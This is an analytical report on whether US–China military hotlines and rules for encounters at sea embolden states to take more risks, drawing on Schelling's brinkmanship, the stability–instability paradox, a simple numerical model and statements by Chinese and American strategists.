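# Do hotlines and other crisis-management mechanisms encourage states to take more risks?

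## The objection and the mechanisms it concerns

Rival states often set up hotlines and agree rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft so that an accident does not grow into a war. Chinese strategists often object that these arrangements are like seat belts for a speeding driver, because they make American military operations near China safer and so encourage more of them. American analysts argue that the same arrangements encourage China to put more pressure on weaker neighbours. There is a similar worry that the US–China channel for AI incidents, announced in September 2026, could become an excuse for faster and less careful AI development.

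### What hotlines and confidence-building measures do

In this report, a crisis-management mechanism is any standing arrangement between rivals for preventing, communicating about or containing a dangerous incident. *Risky Competition* (2022), a study by International Crisis Group, a Brussels-based conflict-prevention organisation, divides the US–China mechanisms into rules and consultations on operational safety, regular defence dialogues, and hotlines.

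A hotline is a communication link reserved for urgent messages between governments or militaries. After a collision or a shooting, each government knows what its own forces did but has to guess whether the other side's action was an accident, a pilot's recklessness or the start of an attack. Crisis Group describes a simulation in which American and Chinese experts responded to the loss of an American reconnaissance plane over a Chinese live-fire drill. The organisers told the Chinese team that its forces had hit the plane by accident, but did not tell the Americans. The Chinese players assumed the Americans already knew, so they didn't mention it in their first call. The Americans thought the Chinese were hiding something and began to wonder whether the shooting was deliberate. They learned the truth only when they asked directly. A hotline can carry this kind of information, but someone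 has to think to send it and the other side has to believe it.

The model for these mechanisms is the Moscow–Washington hotline, set up in 1963 after the Cuban Missile Crisis. It carried text rather than voice, to give each side time to read carefully before answering. Freeman and McFarland (2026), in *Seatbelts for Speeders*, write that the two powers used it dozens of times, that US Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger called it "invaluable in major crises" in 1983, and that other nuclear rivals copied it. Weinberger was praising the line as a way of getting messages through, and his remark has no bearing on whether either government took more risks because it had the line. The hotline's Cold War origins have also been a drawback in Beijing. According to a press report carried on U.S. Pacific Command's website, China long opposed an agreement on military encounters because it implied the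 sort of enmity that had existed between Washington and Moscow.

A confidence-building measure is an agreed practice, such as advance notice of exercises or rules for encounters at sea, meant to make military conduct more predictable. According to *In Confidence*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the premise is that potential adversaries who know more about each other's military intentions are more likely to avoid dangerous misperceptions. *Modernizing Sino-U.S. Confidence-Building Measures* (Witherspoon, Wichterman and Singh, 2024) starts from a broader 1988 definition by Alan Vick, which includes information sharing and rules of the road but also limits on the coercive use of armed forces. It cites China's 1996 agreement with India, which bars combat aircraft from flying within 10 kilometres of the disputed border, as an example of such a limit. The seat-belt objection doesn't apply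 to a rule like this because, like a speed limit, it directly reduces the dangerous activity. The objection applies to measures that make the activity safer without restricting it.

This is roughly the distinction between crisis prevention and crisis management. Prevention deals with the dangerous activity before anything goes wrong, most simply by stopping it, while management contains an incident that has already happened. Washington and Beijing disagree about which activity is dangerous. American officials regard their patrols as lawful and see the danger in unsafe Chinese interceptions, so for them prevention means better conduct by Chinese crews. For Beijing, the danger is the American presence itself. As one Chinese analyst told Crisis Group, "Don't come, and then it will be safe." Anyone who holds this view will see most of what Washington offers as management of a problem that Washington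 could remove by staying away.

The same device can do both jobs, and do them unequally well. In the autumn of 2020 talk spread in Beijing of an imminent American attack on Chinese outposts in the Spratly Islands, in the South China Sea. American defence officials used the Defense Telephone Link, the line between the two defence establishments, to say that no attack was coming, and Chinese officials told them the information was extremely important. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed into American airspace, China's defence minister refused a call on the same link. Crisis Group, writing between the two episodes, had already judged the link significant for prevention and probably of limited value during a crisis. (Prevention in this sense is thinner than the Chinese one. The calls of 2020 headed off a misreading and moved no ships.)

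### Moral hazard and risk compensation

Critics of hotlines usually call the effect they fear moral hazard. Often that is the wrong name.

Moral hazard means taking more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss. The term comes from insurance. A cyclist whose policy covers the full price of a stolen bicycle has less reason to buy a good lock. The policy shifts the loss to the insurer without making the bicycle any harder to steal.

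Risk compensation means taking more risk because a safety device has made the activity less dangerous to oneself. Suppose the same cyclist buys a helmet and starts to ride faster downhill. The helmet makes a crash less likely to injure the cyclist, who would still bear any injury that did occur.

The difference affects which remedies work and whether people end up safer. An insurer can curb moral hazard by making the customer pay part of each loss, but a cyclist who wears a helmet already bears all the harm a crash does to him, so that remedy doesn't apply. An insured owner who goes without a lock makes theft more likely and gains no safety in return, whereas a cyclist who rides faster because of the helmet may still be safer than before, if the extra speed offsets only part of the helmet's protection.

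A hotline mostly resembles the helmet. If an American reconnaissance plane and a Chinese fighter collide, the United States may lose a crew and will certainly face a crisis, with or without a hotline. No third party has agreed to bear those losses, but the hotline makes the collision less likely to lead to something much worse. If the American government flew more missions for that reason, it would be compensating for a reduced risk.

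Strictly speaking, moral hazard requires someone else to bear the harm from a risk. For example, a large state might harass a small neighbour's ships, confident that the neighbour's protector will use the hotline to calm the situation. The neighbour would suffer the damage, the protector would do the work of de-escalating, and the large state would keep whatever it gained. The American complaint about Chinese pressure is somewhat similar. Even the speeding driver is a mixed case, because the seat belt protects the driver while pedestrians bear much of the added danger.

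### Three claims inside the objection

The seat-belt comparison combines three claims that need different evidence. The emboldenment claim is that a mechanism causes a state to take more risks than it otherwise would. The legitimation claim is that states that agree on rules for an activity concede that it is acceptable. The excuse claim is that a mechanism lets a state avoid restraint it would otherwise have to accept.

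Writers easily conflate the claim that a mechanism legitimises a state's operations with the claim that it emboldens the state to take risks. Freeman and McFarland report the view that Beijing sees a code of conduct as legitimising the American operations it wants to prevent, then use "in other words" to introduce the claim that hotlines embolden risky American behaviour. These claims differ because a state can win an argument about its rights without changing its behaviour.

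To illustrate the distinction with an invented example, suppose the United States is flying 100 reconnaissance missions a month near the Chinese coast when the two countries sign a new safety agreement.

- If the emboldenment claim is right, the number goes to, say, 120, where without the agreement it would have stayed at 100.
- If the excuse claim is right, the number may stay at 100, where without the agreement the fear of an accident, or Chinese pressure, would have forced it down to 80.
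- If only the legitimation claim is right, the number is 100 either way, and what Beijing has lost is some of its standing to call the flights illegitimate.

Only the emboldenment and excuse claims predict a change in behaviour, and the change predicted by the excuse claim can't be detected by watching flights, because their number stays the same. The legitimation claim is about law and diplomatic standing, so no count of missions could refute it. A stronger legal position could later lead Washington to fly more, but that would be an indirect form of emboldenment and should be visible in the number of flights.

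### The US–China mechanisms

The main arrangements, in order of age, are these:

- The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Agreement on Establishing a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety* (1998) provides for annual meetings, expert working groups and special meetings on safety at sea, and contains no operating rules.
- The presidential link, announced in April 1998, is a secure telephone line between the two leaders. President Bill Clinton used it that year to ask Jiang Zemin for help in dissuading Pakistan from a nuclear test.
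- The Defense Telephone Link, agreed in February 2008, connects the two defence ministries for calls that they normally arrange in advance; video followed in 2015.
- The notification memorandum. Under the U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding on Notification of Major Military Activities* (2014) the two sides voluntarily brief each other on new defence policies and invite each other to watch exercises.
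- The rules for encounters. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior* (2014) sets out how warships and military aircraft should communicate and keep a safe distance when they meet; a 2015 supplement added detail on encounters in the air.
- The AI incident channel. The two governments agreed to establish it during Xi Jinping's visit to the United States in September 2026, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported.

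Lesser mechanisms include hotlines for space and for cybercrime. The list is likely to grow. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two countries would also speed up their work on military crisis communications.

None of the military agreements on the list caps the number of patrols or keeps forces out of any area, so they are seat belts in the sense the objection requires. The notification memorandum is weaker than its title suggests. Its two original annexes cover speeches, white papers and observers at exercises, and neither requires anyone to announce a patrol. Zhou Bo, an honorary fellow of the Chinese military's Academy of Military Science, wrote in *A Good Beginning, But Only Halfway Done* (2015) that the 2014 rules were the first confidence-building measures the two militaries had concluded. He evidently did not count the 1998 agreement,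 in which the two sides promised to meet.

The wording of that 1998 agreement is also relevant to legitimation. Its purpose is to develop common understandings about what naval and air forces do "when operating in accordance with international law". The two governments disagree about which operations those are, and because the text does not settle the question, an American reader can take the phrase to cover the patrols while a Chinese reader takes it to exclude them. So if agreeing to talk about safety concedes anything, the concession comes from meeting every year to discuss how the patrols should be conducted, and very little of it comes from the agreement's wording.

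American and Chinese experts told Crisis Group that the rules at sea do not cover either country's territorial waters. This is a large gap because freedom of navigation operations, US naval passages meant to challenge maritime claims that Washington considers unlawful, often take place where China says it has territorial waters and the United States says it does not. The two sides therefore cannot agree on whether the rules apply. The hotlines are slow. The normal procedure for the Defense Telephone Link requires 48 hours' notice and allows 24 hours for a reply. A 2015 annex permits requests without notice in a crisis, but an office of China's Central Military Commission still has to approve the call. When American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, Jiang did not take Clinton's call for about a week.

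The consultations have fared better than the hotlines. CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster, reported that American and Chinese officers met in Hawaii in May 2026 under the 1998 agreement. After the previous November's meeting, the Chinese navy said that both sides credited the mechanism with making encounters safer and more professional, according to CGTN (2025). This doesn't answer the objection, which is that mechanisms that work encourage risk-taking, and encounters could become both safer and more frequent. The hotlines' failures are stronger evidence against the objection, since states are unlikely to take more risks because of a hotline that has failed before. But the effect on risk-taking depends on how much protection commanders and politicians think they have, which may not match the record.

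### What the evidence would have to show

Supporting either the emboldenment claim or the excuse claim requires comparing how a state behaves with the mechanism to how it behaves without it, including how often it runs dangerous operations, how close it goes to the other side's forces, and how hard it pushes the other side. Nobody can observe the same state in the same year both with and without a hotline, so every study needs a substitute for the case it can't observe.

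Comparing states' behavior before and after an agreement is a poor way to measure its effect, because rivals tend to negotiate these arrangements after a scare. The talks that produced the 1998 presidential link, for instance, began after the Taiwan Strait confrontation of 1996. Some of the calm after an agreement might only be the scare wearing off, which would make the mechanism look more effective than it is. If the rivalry is deepening for other reasons, though, operations will increase with or without an agreement, and the mechanism will wrongly appear to have caused the increase.

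China's habit of suspending military contacts during crises makes it possible to compare the same two rivals with and without the mechanisms. But China suspends contacts when tension is highest, so a rise in dangerous encounters during a suspension could come from the missing contacts or from the quarrel that led Beijing to suspend them.

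## How a safety mechanism could increase risk-taking: the theory

The idea that a hotline could embolden a state comes from nuclear strategy. In the 1950s, American strategists struggled to make nuclear threats believable, since no sane government would start a nuclear war over a minor provocation. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that a government could instead take steps that raise the risk of a war nobody wants, set off by a false alarm or an officer's panic, for example, and leave its rival to decide whether to keep pushing. He called this "the threat that leaves something to chance".

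### Danger as a restraint

In one of Schelling's examples, a hitchhiker pulls a gun on a driver. The driver can't take the gun away, but can press the accelerator to the floor and refuse to slow down until the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The driver doesn't want to crash, but at that speed a crash might happen anyway, and the hitchhiker can end the danger by giving in. Strategists call this brinkmanship, which means putting pressure on a rival by deliberately raising a shared risk of disaster that neither side fully controls.

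If both of them had good seat belts, a crash would be less likely to kill anyone, so the hitchhiker would have less reason to part with the gun. Similarly, if shared danger restrains a rival, reducing that danger weakens the restraint.

Schelling's algebra shows when this matters. Suppose the hitchhiker gains 1 by keeping the gun, loses *X* by dying in a crash, and gets nothing by giving in. Keeping the gun is worthwhile only if the chance of death is below 1/(1 + *X*). If *X* is 99, the threshold is 1 per cent. Seat belts that cut the chance of death from 1.5 to 0.5 per cent would lead the hitchhiker to keep the gun instead of giving in. If they cut it from 3 to 1.5 per cent, the hitchhiker still gives in. If the chance was already only 0.5 per cent, the hitchhiker was keeping the gun anyway, and the belts just make the ride safer.

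Chinese and American critics of hotlines can both use this argument. The Chinese critics think the danger of a collision restrains American patrols, while the American critics think the danger of a clash with the United States restrains Chinese pressure on weaker neighbours. Stokes and Cooper (2020) apply Schelling's reasoning to Beijing in roughly this way in *Thinking Strategically About Sino-American Crisis Management Mechanisms*.

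Schelling himself did not oppose hotlines. In passages from his 1966 book *Arms and Influence* that appear in a blog post, Isegoria's *Don’t speak directly at him, but speak seriously to some serious audience* (2026), he argued that communication between enemies is the most urgent kind. He also listed equipment for preventing false alarms and unauthorised acts among the military assets over which rivals don't compete. But he recognised that contact between enemies can go badly, and gave the example of a Greek general in ancient Persia who asked to meet the Persian commander to clear up their mutual suspicion. The Persians used the meeting to kill the leaders of the Greek army. Schelling thought the Greeks' mistake was to assume that only trust could remove the danger of distrust.

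Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, finds a rarely noticed tension in Schelling's work. In 1961 Schelling and Morton Halperin published a book on how arms control could help avoid a war neither superpower wanted. That July, President Kennedy read a memo in which Schelling advised that any use of nuclear weapons over Berlin should aim to frighten Soviet leaders with the risk of something worse, and that destroying the targets was incidental. Paul Nitze, a senior American defence official, later said that if the Americans used three weapons, the Soviets might use six and the Americans would reply with twelve, until one side decided on a full first strike. Nitze's objection also applies to keeping encounters at sea dangerous in order to encourage restraint, because this requires the danger to stay at a useful level and nobody has a way to hold it there.

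Schelling's two positions are consistent if we distinguish the danger a government creates on purpose, to apply pressure, from the danger nobody wants, such as the danger from a faulty radar reading. But a hotline reduces both. A call that stops a near miss from turning into a battle works equally well whether the near miss was accidental or meant to frighten the other crew.

### The stability–instability paradox

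In 1965 Glenn Snyder, an American political scientist, made a related argument about nuclear arsenals. He wrote that "stability in the strategic nuclear balance tends to destabilize the conventional balance" (quoted in Bailo and Goldsmith 2021, *No paradox here?*). Once each side has nuclear forces that can survive a surprise attack, neither gains by striking first. Both can expect a small fight to stay small, which makes small fights more tempting. Scholars call this the stability–instability paradox.

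Hiim and Tunsjø (2025), in *The U.S.-China Stability-Instability Paradox*, apply the idea to the U.S.-China rivalry and judge a limited conventional war in maritime East Asia more likely than a land war was in Cold War Europe. A hotline is a much weaker safeguard than a secure nuclear arsenal, but it could also encourage risk-taking by giving leaders more confidence that they can stop a clash before it spreads.

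Robert Jervis, who did much to develop the paradox, came to doubt it. As Bailo and Goldsmith note, he thought a challenger could never be sure that the situation would remain under control, however stable the nuclear balance. His doubt makes hotlines more important to the argument. If uncertainty about control is the only thing still restraining states with secure arsenals, a device for keeping control could weaken that restraint.

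A more serious complication is that danger can restrain the side that would retaliate. *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (Powell 2015) models a challenger who chooses how much force to use against a defender. More force improves the challenger's chance of winning a limited fight but also raises the chance that the fight turns nuclear. In this model, a less stable balance makes large-scale conflict less likely and low-level conflict more likely, so for small provocations the effect is the opposite of the one Snyder described. In Powell's example, the risk of nuclear war deters India from using its superior conventional forces, so Pakistan can pursue low-level conflict that the threat of Indian retaliation would otherwise deter. *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace* (2005) also concludes that the standard paradox wouldn't predict limited Pakistani attacks combined with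 Indian restraint.

The two accounts give opposite predictions about how a hotline affects small provocations. A hotline invites more provocation if fear of escalation mainly restrains the provoker, but discourages it if that fear mainly restrains the state that would retaliate, because the hotline makes retaliation safer. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) treats the brinkmanship and stability–instability logics as separate models that apply in different circumstances, and this seems right for hotlines too. Theory alone can't settle the direction of the effect without evidence about which state the fear of escalation was restraining.

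### A worked example

Even if fear restrains the provoker, as the seat-belt objection requires, a channel doesn't necessarily make war more likely. There may be more operations, but each one is safer. A small model shows how the two effects trade off.

A state chooses how many operations, *n*, to run near a rival's coast in a year. Each operation has a probability *x* of escalating into a serious conflict, which would cost the state *L*. The state runs its most valuable operations first, so each one is worth a little less than the one before, and the *n*th is worth *a* − *cn*. Here *a* reflects how much the state wants to operate in the area at all, and *c* is how quickly the value falls. The state keeps adding operations until the next one is worth only as much as the expected loss it brings, *Lx*. Setting *a* − *cn* equal to *Lx* gives:

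*n* = (*a* − *Lx*)/*c*

The expected number of escalations in the year, *R*, is the number of operations times the risk of each:

*R* = *x*(*a* − *Lx*)/*c*

Let *L* be 10,000 and *c* be 0.1, and suppose a new channel cuts *x* from 0.001 to 0.0004. The numbers are invented and the units don't matter. The table compares a determined state (*a* = 20) with a hesitant one (*a* = 12).

| | Operations without channel | Operations with channel | Expected escalations without channel | Expected escalations with channel |
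|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determined state (*a* = 20) | 100 | 160 | 0.10 | 0.064 |
| Hesitant state (*a* = 12) | 20 | 80 | 0.02 | 0.032 |

Both states run 60 more operations, so the channel emboldens both. But it also cuts the risk that each operation escalates by 60 per cent, so a state would have to run two and a half times as many operations to cancel the benefit. Escalation therefore becomes less likely for the determined state, which runs 1.6 times as many, and more likely for the hesitant state, which runs four times as many.

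The two states differ in how strongly fear of escalation was holding them back. With no risk at all, the determined state would run 200 operations, and fear had cut that by half. The hesitant state would run 120, and fear had cut that to 20. In this model, a small improvement in safety increases the expected number of escalations if fear was suppressing more than half of the operations the state would otherwise run, and reduces it if fear was suppressing less than half. For an improvement as large as the one in the table, the dividing line is at *a* = 14.

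A better channel can also reverse the result for the hesitant state. If the channel cut *x* to 0.0001, the state would run 110 operations, but expected escalations would drop to 0.011, about half the number with no channel. The worst case is a channel that lowers the risk of each operation enough to encourage more operations, but not enough to offset the increase.

The rival may have good reason to refuse a channel even when it makes war less likely. Suppose the rival also loses 10,000 from an escalation, and loses some secrets or prestige from each operation. If it agrees to a channel with the determined state, it avoids 0.036 expected escalations, which is worth 360 to it, but faces 60 more operations. It is worse off if it loses more than 6 from each operation. A loss of that size isn't extreme, since the determined state values its own operations at between 4 and 20 each. A Chinese official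 could therefore accept that a hotline reduces the risk of war and still reasonably turn it down. With the hesitant state, a channel exposes the rival to both more operations and more expected escalations.

### Testing the assumptions

In the model, states hold back only because they risk inadvertent escalation, a slide into wider conflict that neither side intended, through accident or misreading. A hotline mainly reduces this risk. But states may also hold back because they expect the rival to punish them on purpose. Suppose the determined state expects each operation to bring it 10 units of harm in total, as before, but 9 come from deliberate retaliation, such as sanctions or pressure on an ally, and only 1 comes from the risk of accidents. A hotline that cuts the accident risk by 60 per cent reduces the total from 10 to 9.4. The state then runs 106 operations, up from 100, and accidental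 escalations fall by more than half. The objection is strong only where accidents are a large part of what the state fears.

Deliberate retaliation also depends on whether the defender is willing to carry it out. Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, models a defender who decides how strong a force to deploy and a challenger who decides whether to go after a disputed asset. If the challenger goes ahead, the defender either gives way or fights, and any fight might turn nuclear by accident. Deterrence therefore requires that the challenger expect to lose more from war than it would gain, and that the defender be willing to fight. The danger of escalation makes war less attractive to the challenger, but it also makes the defender less willing to fight.

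A simplified version of Schram's conditions shows how a channel could either increase or reduce risk-taking. Let *v* be what the asset is worth to each side, and let *K* be the losses from fighting per unit of time, including the nuclear danger. The challenger holds back only if the defender's chance of winning is at least *v*/*K*, and the defender fights only if that chance is at least 1 − *v*/*K*. Suppose a channel reduces *K* from 10 to 8.

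- For an asset worth 4, the chance of winning that the defender needs for deterrence falls from 0.6 to 0.5. The weak point was the defender's willingness to fight, and the channel has strengthened it.
- For an asset worth 6, the required chance rises from 0.6 to 0.75. Here the challenger's fear was doing the work, and the channel has reduced it.

A channel can therefore make deterrence easier when neither side cares very much about the stakes and harder when both care a great deal. Taiwan looks like the second case. China may value a disputed reef far more than the United States does, and Schram finds the effect difficult to predict when the two sides' valuations differ. He also finds that more escalation risk means fewer wars, partly because defenders give way more often. A channel that lowered the risk could therefore lead to both more wars and fewer successful challenges. His model covers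 armed conflict over an asset and excludes crises like the one over Cuba in 1962, where the danger arose without fighting, so it applies to peacetime patrols only by analogy.

Schram also questions whether danger always makes states more restrained. In his model, the longer the fighting lasts, the greater the chance of a nuclear accident, so a state may use overwhelming force to end it quickly. He interprets the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956 this way. About 30,000 Soviet troops surrounded Budapest, and the revolution was over in eight days. If he is right, making a crisis less dangerous could sometimes lead a state to use less force.

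The worked example also holds the rival's behaviour fixed. But a hotline protects Chinese interceptor crews as much as American patrol crews, and the interceptors might respond by flying closer. Suppose this pushes the risk of each operation back up from 0.0004 to 0.0006. The determined state then runs 140 operations with 0.084 expected escalations, still fewer than with no channel. The hesitant state runs 60 operations with 0.036 expected escalations, more than either of its figures in the table. Beijing could also deliberately try to restore the original level of danger to keep the Americans away. If it succeeded, the number of flights and the risk would return to their original levels, but the crews would be flying closer together.

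A war would hurt both sides, so the determined state stops at 160 operations, short of the 200 it would run if there were no danger. However, the state in the model considers only its own losses, not those of its rival, Japan or the Philippines. With or without a channel, it therefore runs more operations than it would if it had to take everyone's losses into account.

An unreliable channel offers a state less protection to exploit, which limits the extra operations but not necessarily the extra danger. According to Stokes and Cooper, the Defense Telephone Link was used only four times between its creation in 2008 and 2014, and China twice cut it off for long periods in protest at American actions. Suppose a channel works in one crisis out of four, so that the average risk per operation falls only from 0.001 to 0.00085. The determined state goes from 100 operations to 115, and its expected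 escalations barely change. The hesitant state goes from 20 to 35, and its expected escalations rise from 0.02 to about 0.03, nearly as much as with a channel that always works.

This assumes that the state knows how well the channel works. If it wrongly believes that a useless channel has cut the risk to 0.0004, the determined state runs 160 operations at the old risk of 0.001, and expected escalations rise from 0.10 to 0.16. If the channel works but nobody trusts it, the state stays at 100 operations and expected escalations fall to 0.04. On this reasoning, the best channel works better than commanders think it does. Such a channel would be hard to design on purpose, because leaders who have no faith in a hotline may not use it.

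Finally, the model assumes that planners respond to small changes in a small risk, but the number of patrols may depend mostly on how many aircraft are available, what intelligence a government wants or which maritime claims it has decided to challenge. If the determined state has the crews for only 100 operations, it will run 100 with or without the channel, and it keeps all of the safety benefit. I think this assumption is the weakest point of the emboldenment claim, because the rest of the argument depends on fear of escalation limiting the number of operations.

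### What insurers do about it

Insurers have long dealt with a version of this problem. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, an article on insuring AI developers, distinguishes between how much of an activity people do and how carefully they do it, such as how many miles they drive and how cautiously they drive each one. Insurance can lead people to do more of the activity and to take less care. Trout argues that it can still reduce harm overall if the insurer controls its customers' behaviour enough, and lists the usual methods, including deductibles, monitoring, conditions on cover and refusing to pay claims. Each of these methods has a rough counterpart in diplomacy.

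A deductible makes an insurance customer bear part of each loss. States already bear their own losses, so the nearest equivalent would make them pay for harm to the other side as well. For example, they could agree that whoever breaks the rules of an encounter compensates the other crew. In the worked example, an extra cost of 6 per operation would deter the determined state exactly as much as the fear that the channel removed. The state would return to 100 operations, each at the new lower risk, and expected escalations would fall to 0.04. However, Washington and Beijing would first have to agree on who was at fault.

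The annual talks under the 1998 maritime agreement are a form of monitoring, since officers can regularly raise unsafe encounters there. The 2014 rules of behaviour resemble the conditions in an insurance policy that tell a customer how to operate safely. Both address how carefully crews behave, but in the model it is the number of encounters that grows. A cap on operations would address that number directly, but the United States would have to give up some of its patrols.

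Stokes and Cooper suggest that Washington should prioritise wider crisis-management arrangements between China and its neighbours, and maybe make them a precondition for any new bilateral arrangements between China and the United States. Under that precondition, China would get extra protection against a clash with American forces only if it also accepted constraints where it is the stronger side.

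Of the ways insurers discourage carelessness, refusing a claim works least well for hotlines. An insurer that refuses to pay saves money and leaves the careless customer with the loss, but a government that refuses to answer a hotline risks the same war as the caller. Stokes and Cooper worry about emboldening Beijing, but they don't recommend that the United States cut off existing mechanisms or ignore Chinese calls during a crisis.

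## What Chinese and American strategists say

Whether a crisis channel emboldens a state depends on which side the danger was restraining, and strategists in Beijing and Washington usually say it was the other side. Some of their statements are much better evidence than others. Much of the English-language material on the Chinese view comes from Americans describing it, and some of the Chinese writers these Americans cite want more hotlines.

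### The argument in Chinese sources

Hu Bo, who directs a centre for maritime strategy at Peking University, wrote in *The Diplomat* on 9 November 2023 that, from Beijing's perspective, a code of conduct for military encounters "would be like giving seat belts to speeders", because it would let Washington manage the risks of operating around China. He did not say whether Washington would then run more operations or only continue its current ones, so his comparison fits either the emboldenment claim or the excuse claim. The article is also available as Tsinghua CISS's *China-US Maritime Crisis Management* (2023).

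Hu presented the comparison as Beijing's view, so it may predate his use of it. Two days later, Defense Priorities' *Managing the Complex Maritime Disputes That Divide China and the US* (2023) attributed almost the same words to Chinese leaders in general, but with a different complaint, that crisis management lets the United States dismiss China's demands about sovereignty and respect.

Foreign Minister Qin Gang had already said at a press conference in March 2023 that no number of guardrails could prevent a derailment if the United States did not brake and kept speeding down the wrong path. He also complained that Washington's idea of guardrails required China not to respond when attacked. Hu worries that safety measures would work for the Americans. Qin's worry that they would fail is a different objection, because a measure that everyone expects to fail can't embolden anyone.

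Hu had written about the subject at greater length in a 2021 article for a Chinese-language journal of American studies. Jake Rinaldi, an American defence analyst, translates passages from it in the Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC’s Selective Use of Military Hotlines* (2024). Hu argued that in crisis management, major powers always want both to prevent incidents at sea and to limit the adversary with as little effort as possible while keeping their own forces free to act. Rinaldi cites this to explain why Beijing distrusts hotlines with the United States, but Hu was describing major powers in general, and the description fits China too. A Chinese officer who uses a safety meeting to press for fewer American patrols is also trying to limit an adversary with little effort.

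The clearest Chinese statement of the claim that crisis-management mechanisms encourage risk-taking comes from an expert whom International Crisis Group interviewed in September 2021. Drawing on that interview, the organisation reported that Beijing feared very clear commitments on avoiding collisions could make American crews less restrained. This concern is about how carefully crews behave, not how many missions Washington orders. Crisis Group interviewed its Chinese experts remotely and named none of them, though most had current or past ties to government or military think tanks.

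Other Chinese interviewees told Crisis Group that the mechanisms "provide safety" for American operations near China but do less for Chinese forces, which seldom operate near the United States. This complaint is about who benefits, so it would hold even if the number of American patrols never changed. It may weaken with time because, as Crisis Group points out, Chinese ships and aircraft increasingly operate off the coasts of China's East Asian neighbours, where they too would gain from predictable encounters.

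On the record, Chinese officials have made a narrower complaint. In May 2021, after reports that US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin had tried three times to arrange talks with a senior Chinese general, Defence Ministry spokesman Tan Kefei accused Washington of hypocrisy for claiming to want a hotline while adding forces in the region (Haenle 2021, *Why the U.S. and Chinese Militaries Aren’t Talking Much Anymore*). That December, after a meeting under the 1998 maritime agreement, the ministry called the safety of ships and aircraft "indivisible from national security" and blamed American activities for the danger. According to China Daily's *China, US hold maritime military security talks in Shanghai* (2025), the Chinese side repeated the point at talks in April 2025, warning that reconnaissance and high-intensity exercises could cause misunderstandings.

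In these statements, the officials argued that a hotline would not address the real problem, not that it would lead Washington to send more ships or aircraft. That stronger claim comes from academics, anonymous interviews and, most often, foreigners.

### What outsiders report

*Pentagon*, a 2023 *Washington Examiner* news story, contains the bluntest version of the claim that crisis mechanisms encourage risk-taking. Colin Kahl, then the Pentagon's head of policy, had told *Foreign Policy* that Chinese officials seemed to see crisis communications as "an excuse for the United States to create more crises", which it could then manage. Kahl used the word "excuse", but a mechanism that leads a state to create more crises emboldens it. Zack Cooper of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, told the *Examiner* that Kahl's account was "a hundred percent in line" with what he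 heard directly from the Chinese government. Neither man named an official or a document.

Kurt Campbell, who coordinated Asia policy in the Biden White House, gave a milder version in *The U.S.-China Crisis Waiting to Happen* (Foreign Affairs, 2025). He wrote that Beijing thinks a code of conduct would give the United States a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and let it continue its freedom of navigation operations. This is the excuse claim if the operations would merely continue. Campbell also described a fear that agreements with Washington would lock in China's military inferiority, which would be a reason to refuse them even if they didn't affect American behaviour.

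The word "embolden" comes from Tong Zhao, a Chinese nuclear-policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment. Rinaldi quotes him as saying that Chinese leaders fear effective hotlines "could actually embolden perceived American military provocations", especially close-range surveillance. Rinaldi took the quotation from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) of 24 June, the day the magazine promoted an article by Christian Ruhl on why the US–China hotline doesn't work. Zhao was reporting the leaders' fear, and he distances himself from it somewhat by calling the provocations "perceived".

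Zhao emphasised a different point in an interview the same month with Mishra (2024), in *China*. He said that China had long considered crisis prevention and crisis management useful to discuss, though it was reluctant to discuss other nuclear matters. He said it was reluctant to accept specific measures largely because it disagreed with Western countries about which military behaviour is risky. If he is right, progress would require debating the patrols themselves, and a better hotline would change little.

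Rinaldi goes further than the people he quotes. He suggests that Beijing might fear hotlines would lead the United States to sail closer to reefs that China claims and fly more reconnaissance missions along the Chinese coast. These are clear, testable versions of the emboldenment claim, but he cites no Chinese text for them.

Freeman and McFarland likewise attribute the seat-belt view to Chinese leaders, based on expert assessments. The American accounts broadly agree, but they are probably not independent, because they draw on the same articles and often on conversations with the same small group of Chinese officers and scholars. A Chinese official who tells an American visitor that hotlines encourage patrols is also bargaining, because the remark makes Chinese cooperation look like a favour that Washington should return.

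### Chinese support for stronger mechanisms

Hu still supports some hotlines despite the seat-belt comparison. In his 2021 article he called for one between Chinese and American theatre commands, the headquarters that run operations in a region. He explains why in Tsinghua CISS's version of his 2023 article. The presidents have a hotline, and the crews of ships and aircraft that meet unexpectedly can already talk to each other. But fleets, theatre commands and joint staffs have no regular channel, though commanders at all those levels would quickly become involved in a crisis.

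Hu also proposed starting with the uncontested high seas and moving on to the South China Sea, the East China Sea and the Taiwan Strait once the two militaries had enough practice and trust. This would avoid most of his objection, because China has no sovereignty claims on the high seas that an agreement could weaken, and Beijing does not consider the American ships there reckless.

In the abstract of *Systemic obstacles and possible solutions to crisis management* (2022), Hu argues that the Cold War is a poor guide to the US–China military rivalry and that the two countries should concentrate on controlling their competition instead of trying to remove mutual distrust. He seems to have thought that trust had to come later, if at all. According to Freeman and McFarland, Hu thinks the two rivalries differ partly because the Soviet Union was roughly America's military equal and China is not,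 so China can't negotiate as freely.

Official practice has moved some way towards Hu's proposal. Beijing cancelled talks between theatre commanders in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. But in September 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo of US Indo-Pacific Command spoke by phone with General Wu Yanan of China's Southern Theatre Command.

In *Strengthening Sino-US Maritime Crisis Management*, Wang Xue (2024), a Chinese researcher then visiting a Singapore institute, also wants China to improve the mechanisms. Wang blames American forces for coming too close, but makes practical recommendations: a new framework for crisis prevention and communication, clear minimum distances between ships or aircraft, and norms for unmanned vehicles. Wang also says the present rules were mainly meant for chance meetings. When an American destroyer sails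 past a disputed reef and a Chinese warship comes out to drive it away, both crews are there on purpose. Wang thinks the rules hardly apply to these "intentional encounters" and that the two sides should work out how to handle them.

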